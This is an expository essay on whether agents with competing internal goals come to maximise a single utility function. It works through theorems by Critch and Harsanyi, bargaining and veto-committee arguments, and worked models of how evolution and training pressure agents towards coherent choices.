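An agent will rewrite its own decision rule only if it can find something wrong with the present one. An agent with nothing but circular preferences has little reason to find fault, because it wanted every trade that took it round the circle. A winner-take-all agent has more reason, because each of its goals ranks outcomes consistently, and a circuit of the three shelter sites leaves it 1.2 worse off on each of food, warmth and safety. All three goals therefore give it a reason to change the rule. But different changes may serve different goals best, and the agent need not end up with a single utility function.

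### Why an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum

The result closest to a theorem for composite agents is about whole policies. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who share one machine, such as two nations with a joint AI system or a couple with a household robot. The mathematics applies equally to two goals inside one agent. It needs three conditions. The goals share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, each goal values a lottery at its expected utility, and the agent can mix policies. To mix two policies, the agent draws a random number at the start, follows one policy or the other depending on the draw, and never draws again. Under these conditions, a policy that leaves no Pareto improvement maximises the expected value of

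w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1.

The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with the first goal's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second goal's on the vertical. The agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by mixing them, so the set of achievable points is convex (it has no dents or holes). If a policy is efficient, no achievable point lies both above it and to the right of it. The region above and to the right is also convex and does not overlap the achievable set, so a straight line through the efficient point separates the two. This line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of improvements. Its equation is therefore w₁x + w₂y = constant, with no negative weights, and every achievable point lies on or below it, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than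 the efficient one.

In the food-and-water example, A gives (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (9, 9). If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 9 for C, so C wins for any w between 0.1 and 0.9.

This result requires that the robot can mix policies. Suppose C gave only (4, 4). Neither A nor B is better than C for both goals, so C is efficient among the three pure policies. But no weights select it, because under any weights A or B scores at least 5, while C scores 4. If the robot can toss a coin between A and B, it can get (5, 5), which is better than C for both goals, so C is no longer efficient.

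An efficient policy avoids both faults of the winner-take-all robot. It never wastes resources going in a circle, since staying put would be better for every goal, and it never passes over a compromise that would be better for every goal on average. But an efficient policy can still be very unfair. Critch points out that a policy that serves the first party and ignores the second is Pareto optimal. In the example, a robot that always goes to A is efficient, and it maximises a weighted sum in which food has a weight of 0.9 or more.

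### What the theorem takes for granted

The economist John Harsanyi proved a better-known result of this kind in 1955, about combining the preferences of a society's members. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe it, Harsanyi assumed that each individual and the social observer who judges on everyone's behalf satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the observer respects unanimous preferences. Under these assumptions, the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions.

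The sheltering robot respects unanimity as well. If every goal scores one site at least as high as another, and some goal scores it higher, there is no bid against it. But Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to the robot, because the theorem assumes that the observer satisfies Transitivity, and the robot as a whole violates it. To argue from the theorem that the robot must come to maximise a weighted sum would be to assume the property in dispute.

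Critch's version assumes efficiency over entire policies instead of orderly preferences for the agent as a whole. This is also demanding, because the agent or its designer has to compare complete plans for every situation before acting, whereas a winner-take-all agent compares bids one moment at a time. Both theorems also assume that each goal is already an expected-utility maximiser. If one goal were a strict priority list, like the cleaning robot's, or had circular preferences, no weighted sum would follow. The theorems therefore do not explain how the individual goals became expected-utility maximisers.

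They also leave the weights open. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) lists several problems with them. The weights are all positive only under a stronger unanimity condition. They may not be unique unless, for each individual, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that nobody can fix the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply. If the warmth scores were doubled, their weight would have to be halved to keep the robot's choices the same. With equal weights and the original scores, the sums for the three sites are 4, 5 and 6, so C wins. Doubling the warmth scores changes the sums to 5, 8 and 6, so B wins, although the warmth goal's preferences haven't changed.

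### Goals that hold different beliefs

Two goals in one agent may also come with different beliefs. In Humphrys's design, each goal learns its own values from its own rewards, so one could come to predict rain where another predicts sun. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is then no longer efficient.

Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Bob's probabilities are the other way round. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before the cake arrives.

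No agent with fixed weights can carry it out. If Alice's weight is below one third, such an agent gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds it splits the cake, and above two thirds it gives Alice the whole cake. At the two thresholds it can break ties by colour, but either Alice or Bob still expects at most 20.

After each observation, an efficient agent has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what was observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3. Over time the agent favours the values of whichever party predicts better, as if it were settling a bet between them.

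Such an agent still maximises expected utility in a formal sense. Critch shows that it behaves as if a hidden coin flip had determined both how the world works and whose utility counts, and as if it were learning the result from its observations. Its values seem to change with the colour of a cake to an observer who sees only its choices. Critch suggests that the agent might experience this shift as finding the answer to a moral question. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have decided not to revise their own. If Alice knew that Bob had seen evidence she had not, she might prefer to give up some of her weight in exchange for the information.

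### A deal or a takeover

The theorem describes the outcome if the goals reached a bargain in which none could do better without another doing worse. In Humphrys's robots, a goal is only a set of learnt numbers and cannot negotiate. A bargain requires either goals complex enough to model the future or a designer who arranges the deal for them.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, asked in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* why an artificial general intelligence should have one permanent goal at the top, directing all its abilities. An agent that already has such a goal will protect it, but that does not explain how the agent got it. Human goals change over time, people often welcome the change, and human abilities have grown enormously all the same.

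The writer Rob Bensinger answered that an agent whose goals change resembles a group of agents fighting over resources. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf with different goals at every full moon. Once human Alice is strong enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or otherwise take control. Or the two could agree to become a single agent that optimises a compromise between their utility functions. Both would prefer this to a future in which one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off, with both losing resources. Bensinger adds that the agent's selves at different times can agree that a stable goal would be best but disagree about whose goal it should be.

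The food-and-water robot can end in takeover or compromise, depending on which reforms are available. Suppose it can adopt a permanent policy, which it chooses by its usual bidding rule. If the options are "always A", "always B", "always C" and "no change", food bids 10 for "always A" and water bids 10 for "always B". Neither proposes "always C", and whichever goal wins the tie takes control for good. If the only options are "always C" and "no change", the robot adopts the compromise, because each goal values "always C" at 9 and "no change" at 5. After either reform the robot maximises a weighted sum, but the takeover leaves one goal with 0. The bidding rule can therefore make the robot miss the compromise when it chooses a reform, just as it did when it chose actions.

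In reply to Bensinger, nostalgebraist argued that optimising hard for a slightly wrong target goes badly, and that an agent which knows this would hesitate to rebuild itself around any fixed target. Goals that keep competing can still correct one another, whereas an agent that had merged them with the wrong weights would defend those weights. The objection is strongest for agents like people, who cannot write down exactly what they want.

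This objection counts less against expected utility in general than against choosing weights too early. An agent can be uncertain about the right weights and average over the possibilities. Suppose the food-and-water robot thinks the correct weight on food is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If it has to decide at once, it goes to C and scores 9. If it could learn the correct weight first, it would go to A for weights above 0.9 and to B for weights below 0.1, but its average score would rise only to 9.1. Waiting helps little here because C is a good compromise. Without C, the robot would average 5 if it had to decide at once and 7.5 if it could learn the weight first. Hesitation therefore makes most sense for an agent whose goals conflict sharply. Another answer to nostalgebraist describes designs, proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, in which a system keeps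 learning what its utility function should be and acts cautiously in the meantime.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to nostalgebraist, saw some hope in AI systems that have no clear goals. He compared them to humans, who are not fanatically devoted to anything. He argued that such agents would still share some purposes, including a long period of reflection to work out more detailed goals, because leaving the universe unused means giving up whatever it could be used for. If he is right, agents that hesitate to adopt a definite goal may still adopt one later, and which one they adopt depends on their reflection.

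Other contributors to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* disagreed about how strongly agents are pulled towards a fixed overall goal. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that sufficiently rational parts of an agent should agree on an efficient joint policy and so act as though they had one utility function, but he expects each new value to negotiate with the old ones over where it applies. A commenter called TekhneMakre wrote that the claim that only goal-optimisers are stable under their own reflection is "very much not a theorem", and cited satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough and so may see no need to change themselves. A later reviewer thought the pull would be tiny if it existed at all, since the same argument would predict that humans are automatically strategic, and they are not. None of them offers a model for calculating its strength.

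### Committees in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* treats an agent as a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. If one of two members likes pepperoni on pizza and the other likes mushrooms, the committee will add either topping to a plain pizza but will not swap one for the other. No utility function fits these preferences, yet nobody can exploit them to drain the committee's money through a series of trades. Wentworth argues that, for a finite set of options, such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. He also applies the model to financial markets, where the distribution of wealth among traders affects what the market as a whole will accept, and the traders never vote to redistribute that wealth.

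If every goal could veto a change, the sheltering robot would never move between sites, because every move makes at least one goal worse off. It could not go in circles, but it would have no preference between any two sites. The food-and-water robot would be stuck as well. At A, it would reject a move to C that left it 1 point worse off on food and 9 points better off on water. Under winner-take-all, the goal with the highest bid can force a change, so the winner-take-all robot would accept that move, but it would also accept the moves that take it round a circle.

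In *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth and David Lorell claim that the members of a veto committee would sign contracts until they shared one utility function. Their example has five pizzas:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they can only swap mushroom for pepperoni by going through anchovy, they never get pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which each gives up one veto.

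Suppose half the time they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy once, and half the time they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni once. Without the contract, David averages 2 and John 1.5. With it, they have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David averages 2.5 and John 2. But if they start with anchovy three times out of four, the same contract cuts David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he refuses to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, they have anchovy as often as without the contract, pepperoni replaces mushroom, and each gains 0.25.

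They generalise from this case. Suppose a system prefers option A to option B, but has no preference between a third option, C, and either of them. They argue that a randomised contract can then shift some probability from B to A without changing the probability of C. Such a contract is available whenever no utility function fits the system's preferences, so the members keep signing contracts until one does fit, unless bargaining breaks down.

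Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several gaps in it. The argument assumes that the committee looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. The members must agree on how often each offer will come, or there may be no probabilities that suit both, although differing beliefs would also make bets possible. The value of a pizza that the committee intends to swap later changes as time runs out. Contracts may also be expensive to make, and members with private information may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

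Thornley objected that the argument assumes a short-sighted veto rule. A committee with foresight would trade mushroom for anchovy if it knew that an offer of pepperoni was coming, and it would get pepperoni without completing its preferences. A short-sighted committee would not know what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change. Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley answered that it can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and choose on that basis. In his view, the original argument shows only that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences, which would be outside pressure rather than a bargain within the agent.

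Even a designer might gain nothing by fixing an agent's preference between two options in advance. In Thornley's counterexample, an agent has no preference between A and B, and two traps are equally likely. In one, choosing A forfeits an improved A, and in the other, choosing B forfeits an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it loses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p.

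Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to protect them. Turning a gap between A and B into a preference for A never makes the agent act against its current preferences. An agent that already prefers A to B, however, would resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose B. Gaps could therefore disappear without any bargain to close them, because the agent may not resist the change.

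The contract argument assumes that the system's preferences contain no cycles, so it does not directly cover a winner-take-all agent. Its method can still be applied to such an agent, and it works well on the sheltering robot.

### Keeping a bargain

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a composite agent whose goals might never merge completely. He assumes that the agent's goals are subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests, and that a higher-level goal of making the agent's goals more systematic has to bargain with the others. He also assumes that external incentives affect the bargaining positions but do not dominate the outcome. Such an agent keeps some loyalty to its earlier goals, much as an adult may keep a childhood promise, and a simple subagent can retain influence that it secured before the others became more intelligent.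 One simple overarching goal emerges only in the limiting case where the higher-level goal has an arbitrarily strong bargaining position.

Ngo calls these ideas speculative, and he finds it hard to say what would make agreements binding when nobody outside the agent enforces them. Later versions of the agent may be under great pressure to break promises that earlier, less informed versions made. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past commitments can expect its future self to break its current ones, so it has an interest in keeping the past ones.

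Binding agreements matter for the weighted-sum result because much of the gain comes from trades across situations. Suppose the food and water goals bargain separately each day using John Nash's bargaining rule, which here means maximising the product of their expected scores, since each side's fallback is zero. On wet days they choose between (food, water) scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10), so they toss a coin and expect (5, 5). On dry days they choose between (10, 0) and (0, 2), so they toss a coin again and expect (5, 1). If wet and dry days are equally common, the average is (5, 3). A single agreement covering both kinds of day gives food its preferred option on every dry day and water its preferred option on every wet day, which raises the average to (5, 5). Any fixed weight on food between one sixth and one half produces this plan.

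If a dry day comes first, the food goal gets its 10 and then has to give way when the rain starts. Unless something enforces the agreement, the goals go back to bargaining each day, and the agent as a whole does not maximise any fixed weighted sum. It also violates Independence because, like the mother with one treat and two children, it prefers a coin toss between the two options to either of them outright. Ngo cites the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who argues that the result of a bargain need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and rejects Independence in particular. In the example, this is true of bargains struck one day at a time, but binding agreements over complete plans do maximise a weighted sum.

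### What the three goals would have to settle

The sheltering robot moves from C to B because of warmth's bid, from B to A because of food's bid, and from A to C because of safety's bid. To stop the circle, it's enough for one goal to give up one bid:

| Goal that gives up its bid | Site where the robot stops | Food | Warmth | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Food | B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
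| Warmth | C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Whichever goal yields is left with the site to which it gives its lowest score, 0. Stopping the journeys spares every goal the losses they cause, but each does better if another goal yields.

Weighting the goals does not resolve this conflict, because the best site depends on the weights. Site A has the highest weighted sum when food's weight is above 0.4 and safety's is below 0.2. B has the highest when food's weight is below 0.4 and warmth's is above 0.4, and C when warmth's weight is below 0.4 and safety's is above 0.2. At weights of exactly 0.4 for food, 0.4 for warmth and 0.2 for safety, all three sites score 1.6, and so does every lottery over them. Because these weights are all positive and the scores are equal, no site or lottery over sites is a Pareto improvement on another. Pareto efficiency therefore doesn't narrow down where the robot should live, although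 it does rule out the wasted journeys.

Whether the goals would agree also depends on what each would get without an agreement. Critch lists this fallback among the things his theorem leaves out. Suppose the fallback is that the robot shelters every night, moves on every day, and loses 0.4 per move. It would then average about 1.27 for food, 0.93 for warmth and 1.6 for safety. Settling permanently at any one site would leave one goal with 0, so that goal would do better if the robot kept circling. If the fallback is instead to stay at A, the food goal already has its best site and would do worse at any other. The goals would also have to agree on a common scale for their scores, and if they had to report the scores themselves, each could gain by exaggerating. Critch mentions this incentive for parties who might overstate how well they would do without a deal.

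The goals can agree to waste less energy without settling any of this. If the robot stayed a hundred nights at each site before moving on, the goals would keep their present shares of its time, and the loss from travel would fall from 0.4 a night to 0.004. Every goal would gain almost 0.4 a night. The goals could also use Wentworth and Lorell's method and draw lots, with equal chances, to decide which of them gives up its bid. Ignoring the first move, the expected value per night is then 1.67 for food, 1.33 for warmth and 2 for safety, which is 0.4 more for each than circling gives. After the draw, the robot's preferences among the three sites are transitive, though gambles over the sites could still lead it in circles. Thornley's rule against accepting anything worse than a refused option would stop the pump without any agreement.

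Under each of these reforms, the bidding rule still decides every other choice. A complete merger would require weights that cover every site the robot might find, and the goal that lost the draw would have to accept them permanently. If safety lost and the robot settled at A, then under the old rule safety would still outbid the other goals for a move to C.

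## How strong selection must be: models of evolution and training

Even if an agent never reconciles its competing goals, selection might stop it from choosing in circles. How well this works depends on how much the agent loses each time it goes around a circle, how often its surroundings lead it into one, and how much it would lose by choosing more consistently. Depending on these three quantities, selection can eliminate circular choices within a few dozen generations or preserve them.

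### How a theorem could change an agent

A proof that circular preferences lead to losses does not by itself change an agent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways in which the argument could affect real agents. The agent may have a reason to reform its own preferences, the people or selection procedures that produce it may favour greater coherence, or coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. Grace works out only the first and expects the other two to be similar, but says she hasn't thought them through.

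Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace replied that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, whether or not an observer could invent a utility function to match it. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The program may have wanted this sequence. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change its policy. Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one is happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree between the mountains and the sea. The cars look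 the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep roughly the preferences it started with. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. But she concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, humans still make the choices described in the Allais paradox, which violate Independence. She doesn't treat this as decisive evidence that the pressure is weak, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans far longer to develop, and because evolution may have favoured some apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy in social animals.

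AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a companion page mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the problem, which is hard if the problem lies in the relations among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, rather than concluding that losing money must be good because each trade was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure towards coherence exists but may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

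The sheltering robot meets the third condition, because the wasted energy is a loss under each of its goals. It fails the first because its goals carry no information about one another, and the fourth because they have no access to the rule that picks the winner. Any pressure on such a robot must therefore come from its makers or from competition.

### A model of competition

Imagine a large population of agents in which each leaves copies of itself in proportion to its resources. Some of the agents choose in circles and the others don't. In each generation, an inconsistent agent meets a money pump with probability *p* and loses a share *L* of its resources to it. A consistent agent never loses anything to a pump, but it spends a share *c* of its resources on the extra time or energy that consistency takes. As long as these numbers are small, the advantage of the consistent agents per generation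 is

s = pL − c.

The ratio of consistent to inconsistent agents grows by a factor of 1 + *s* every generation. For the consistent agents to grow from 1% to 99% of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801)/ln(1 + *s*) generations, or roughly 9.2/*s*.

The sheltering robot loses 1.2 on each goal in one circuit of the three sites. If everything it owns is worth 100 on the same scale, *L* is 1.2%.

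| Chance of a pump (p) | Cost of consistency (c) | Advantage (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.012% | Consistent agents go from 1% to 99% in about 77,000 generations |
| 1% | 0.1% | −0.088% | Inconsistent agents go from 1% to 99% in about 10,400 generations |
| 8.3% | 0.1% | 0 | Neither type has an advantage |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.1% | Consistent agents go from 1% to 99% in about 840 generations |

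If consistency doesn't reduce fitness and agents meet a money pump once every hundred generations, the consistent agents win, but this would take almost two million years at 25 years per generation. If consistency reduces fitness by one part in a thousand, the inconsistent agents win unless they meet a pump in more than about 8% of generations. When an exploiter is always present, the same reduction hardly matters.

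The loss *L* also depends on how long a pump runs. If the robot went round ten times before anything stopped it, it would lose 12%, and consistency would be a net advantage once *p* exceeded 0.83%. This creates selection pressure for stopping early, and an agent that stops after one circuit gets most of the benefit of consistency while its preferences remain circular.

Selection acts much more strongly against missing good compromises than against circular choice. The food-and-water robot averages 5 on each goal when it alternates between the two extreme sites, but the compromise would give it 9 on each. This loss doesn't depend on meeting a trader, so *p* is 1. If the number of copies an agent leaves is proportional to its score, agents that take the compromise multiply 1.8 times as fast and go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 16 generations. Selection should therefore remove a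 tendency to miss good compromises long before it affects circular choice, provided that a variant that finds them is available and needs few extra resources.

### Why small advantages get lost

The model so far assumes an endless population. In a finite one, some agents leave more copies than others by luck, and one type can die out or take over without having any advantage. Biologists call this random drift. Suppose a single consistent agent appears in a population of *N* inconsistent ones, and each agent inherits its way of choosing from one parent. The standard formula in population genetics gives the chance that the newcomer's descendants eventually take over as

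(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

If *s* is zero, every agent is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population, so the chance is 1/*N*, or 0.1% in a population of 1,000. If *s* is 0.012%, as in the first row of the table, the chance rises only to 0.112%. A single inconsistent agent in a population of 1,000 consistent ones has a 0.088% chance of taking over. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, such a population would be consistent about 56% of the time.

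Harmful mutations are probably more common than helpful ones, however, because there are more ways to break a consistent set of preferences than to repair one. If they were ten times as common, the same population would be consistent only about 11% of the time, even though consistency has an advantage and no drawbacks. With an advantage of 1.1%, a population of 1,000 would be consistent almost all the time, whether harmful mutations were ten times as common or only equally common.

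As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when *s* is smaller than 1/*N*, so selection reliably favours an advantage of 0.012% only in populations well above 8,000. Even in a population of a million, a new consistent agent has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of founding a line that takes over, so the mutation would have to occur thousands of times before it was likely to take over.

### How often anyone exploits a circle

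One objection to the coherence argument is that exploitable agents rarely lose much. Few environments contain a trader who knows an agent's preferences and offers the right trades in the right order, and an agent that notices its losses can stop trading. In the model, this means *p* is small.

The objection is stronger because maximising expected utility takes so much computation. An agent that is uncertain about 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states of the world to consider, and the formula adds up a term for each state, for every available act. No real agent can do this in a rich environment, so it has to use shortcuts, which can bring inconsistencies back. Checking for circles in its preferences is no easier, because 1,000 options contain about 166 million sets of three. An agent could avoid circles by giving each option one score and always choosing the option with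 the higher score. This takes little computation if any scores will do, but scores that reflect what the options are worth require the long calculation. The size of *c* therefore depends on whether selection requires only consistency or also good choices.

The opposing argument is that consistent agents themselves raise *p*. *Agency and Coherence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others reach their destination by a wasteful route. A few never undo their own work, so they reach useful situations more often and spread. At first, the incoherent replicators lose resources only by chance. But once coherent agents exist, they can seek out incoherent ones and exploit them for resources.

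To include this in the model, we can assume that *p* is 1% when there are no consistent agents and rises in a straight line to 100% as they take over the population. With *L* at 1.2% and *c* at 0.1%, consistent agents have an advantage only once they make up more than about 7.4% of the population. Above that share, their advantage grows as they spread. Below it, *p* is too low for the benefit of consistency to outweigh *c*, so a group that starts at 1% shrinks and dies out. Consistent agents must therefore become common for some other reason before exploitation makes it hard to remain inconsistent.

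Whether this threshold exists depends on whether another agent gains what the inconsistent one loses. Nobody gains the energy that the sheltering robot wastes by walking in circles, but a trader can collect a fee from exploiting circular preferences. A consistent agent that found one victim per generation and kept the 1.2% would more than make up for its 0.1% disadvantage, so it could spread even when it was rare. But consistency alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent would also have to find victims and work out their preferences. An agent with circular preferences about shelter could do this just as well to exploit someone with circular preferences about food. As victims become rarer, exploiters also gain less from looking for them, which could bring *p* down again before the last inconsistent agents disappear. Human markets, where traders can profit from one another's mistakes, are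 a natural place to look for this process.

A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* pointed out that selection favours coherence only if coherence takes few resources or the task is long. One agent takes one unit of time per step and never errs, while another takes 0.99 units but behaves incoherently in 1% of steps. The commenter calculates that the faster agent wins on average up to a depth of 68 steps, presumably because one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake is 50.5%, and for 69 steps it falls just below half. If a mistake only means repeating the step, the faster agent needs 0.99/0.99 = 1 unit of time per successful step on average, so the two agents are level however long the task is. Long chains of dependent steps thus favour consistency only if mistakes are hard to undo. The commenter agreed that agents that exploit incoherence would change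 the calculation, provided that they could evolve in the first place.

### What training corrects

Most machine-learning systems improve through gradient descent. After each batch of examples, it slightly changes every parameter of the network in the direction that would have reduced the error or increased the reward on those examples. A situation affects the result in proportion to how often it comes up and how much reward depends on it, much as *p* and *L* multiply in the model of competition. If a money pump never comes up in training, it contributes nothing to these changes, however much the agent would lose to it later.

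*Agency and Coherence* predicts that training will exert weaker pressure than rivals would, because most models train alone, with no other agents looking for their weaknesses. Systems that learn by playing against copies of themselves are an exception, since one copy can exploit another's weaknesses. The essay also says that even weak pressure accumulates over enough training. That is true for losses that are rare in the training data, but if the data contains no money pumps, even a hundred times as much training creates no pressure against them.

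Training can correct rare faults much faster than evolution, though. Suppose luck makes an agent's reward vary by about 10% from one episode to the next, and a pump that reduces reward by 1.2% comes up in one episode out of a hundred. A procedure that compares only the total rewards of two agents, as evolution does, must detect an average difference of 0.012%. It would need about 1.4 million episodes with each agent before the difference was as large as the typical error of the comparison. Reinforcement learning can instead compare the results of accepting and refusing the trade when it is offered. To meet the same standard, it would need about 139 encounters for each choice, or 278 in all, which take about 28,000 episodes. The advantage is smaller in a real network, because the same parameters also control behaviour in other situations.

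But this precision also makes it possible to fix a fault without fixing its cause. The sheltering robot can escape the pump by learning to refuse the move from C to B, which takes one adjusted bid. The losses then stop, and so does the pressure to change anything else.

In a dialogue with Richard Ngo, quoted in *Agency and Coherence*, Yudkowsky is more optimistic about how far such corrections reach. Someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. A training process that penalises such losses makes each small part of the agent fit better with the others. Yudkowsky compares this to arithmetic, where a person can reach a true conclusion through a long chain of correct steps without checking each statement against every number. He argues that many local corrections can similarly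 add up to behaviour that approximates maximising a utility function, even if no part of the agent calculates one.

How widely the corrections generalise depends on what the network learns from each one. For example, 100 kinds of fruit have 4,950 exchange rates between them. If the network stores one price for each fruit, it can learn all these rates from 99 well-chosen trades, and it will then be consistent in trades it has never seen. If it stores a separate reaction to each pair, the same 99 trades leave 4,851 rates unlearned, and any of them could allow a money pump. Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic fits the first network better, because the rules of arithmetic apply to all numbers. A winner-take-all agent is somewhere in between. Each of its goals has one score per option, but the bidding rule doesn't ensure that the resulting decisions are consistent.

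In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod (2023) doubts that training produces anything like a utility maximiser. DragonGod calls an agent strongly coherent if a single fixed utility function over states of the world describes its decisions well, and argues that humans and other animals are not like this. Their values are context-dependent influences on decisions, and each becomes stronger or weaker according to the rewards that followed when it was active. Evolution selected for genetic success, but it produced creatures that value friendship, play and safety for their own sake. On this view, selection normally produces a collection of habits of thought that worked well in the past.

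DragonGod labels all this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments that measure whether systems become more coherent with longer training. The evidence from animals is also limited, because it shows only that evolution gave them goals other than genetic success. A creature that values friendship and play could still trade one against the other consistently. Researchers can test whether animals do this by offering them choices.

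One participant in the discussion of *Contra "Strong Coherence"* accepted that values depend on context but expected them to interfere with one another less over time. They thought an agent would resolve the conflicts it cared about most, but would stop before it had one utility function for everything, because going further would conflict with the values it already had. The model of competition predicts a similar result, with selection removing only the worst inconsistencies, if inconsistencies stay about as hard to remove while the remaining ones become rarer and less harmful.

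Another commenter objected that agents with flexible values can still build a separate utility maximiser, for instance by wrapping a mind in a loop that generates and scores plans. DragonGod answered that people know how to write such maximisers only for simplified virtual worlds, and that the search and training they use to obtain capable systems don't produce them. The commenter replied that people could learn how within a few years, while the argument works only if such systems are impossible to build even deliberately. Deliberate design is one of Grace's routes, and the strength of selection has little bearing on it, since a designer can choose a structure that selection would never reach.

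### Reward and the agent's own goals

Selection pressure comes only from losing resources that affect how many copies an agent leaves. Losses in the model of competition are of this kind, but losses in the money-pump arguments are judged by the agent's own preferences, and the two need not match.

Suppose someone trains the sheltering robot as a night watchman and rewards it each time it arrives at a different site. A robot that goes round the circle all night gets more reward than one that settles down, so *L* in the formula is now negative and training will strengthen the preferences that keep the robot moving. It still loses 1.2 on food, warmth and safety with each circuit, so by its own goals it is being pumped.

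A consistent agent can come under pressure in the same way. Grace describes a buyer who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. If the AI consistently prefers balls bought on Tuesdays, it has no reason to reform itself. The buyer still has a reason to reform it, because the two together could have done better.

Selection can also determine which goal wins, regardless of what bargaining between the goals would have produced. If survival depends only on food, robots that always go to site A will outlast the others. They choose consistently, but give the safety goal no weight. When selection produces a weighted sum, the weights therefore come from what the environment or the trainer rewards. A population could become consistent even though the old circle would have served most of the goals inside each agent better.

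### Conflict in the best possible design

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) proved mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. This holds even if the whole system has one purpose and natural selection acts only on the whole. Internal conflict in such a system is therefore not necessarily a leftover that selection has yet to remove.

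A simple example of this kind, which is not theirs, shows how a limit on computation can make conflict worthwhile. An animal must decide whether to leave its burrow. If it goes out, it gains *f* in food but loses *d* to danger and *w* to cold. Staying in is worth zero. The three amounts are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The ideal animal adds up the two losses and goes out when *f* is greater than *d* + *w*. It gains an average of 1/24, or about 0.042, per decision.

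Now suppose the animal has no circuit for adding. One module wants to go out and bids according to the food, two others want to stay in and bid according to the danger and the cold, and the highest bid decides. If each module bids the full amount at stake, the animal goes out too often, because it compares the food with the larger cost alone. Its average gain is exactly zero, so it would do just as well if it never left the burrow. But suppose the food module multiplies its bid by some factor *k* between 0 and 1. At a given level of food, the animal goes out if both costs are below *kf*, which has a probability of (*kf*)². When it does go out, each cost averages *kf*/2, so its net gain is *f* − *kf*. Averaged over all levels of food, this comes to

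k²(1 − k)/4,

which is highest when *k* is two thirds. The animal then earns 1/27 per decision, or 89% of the ideal.

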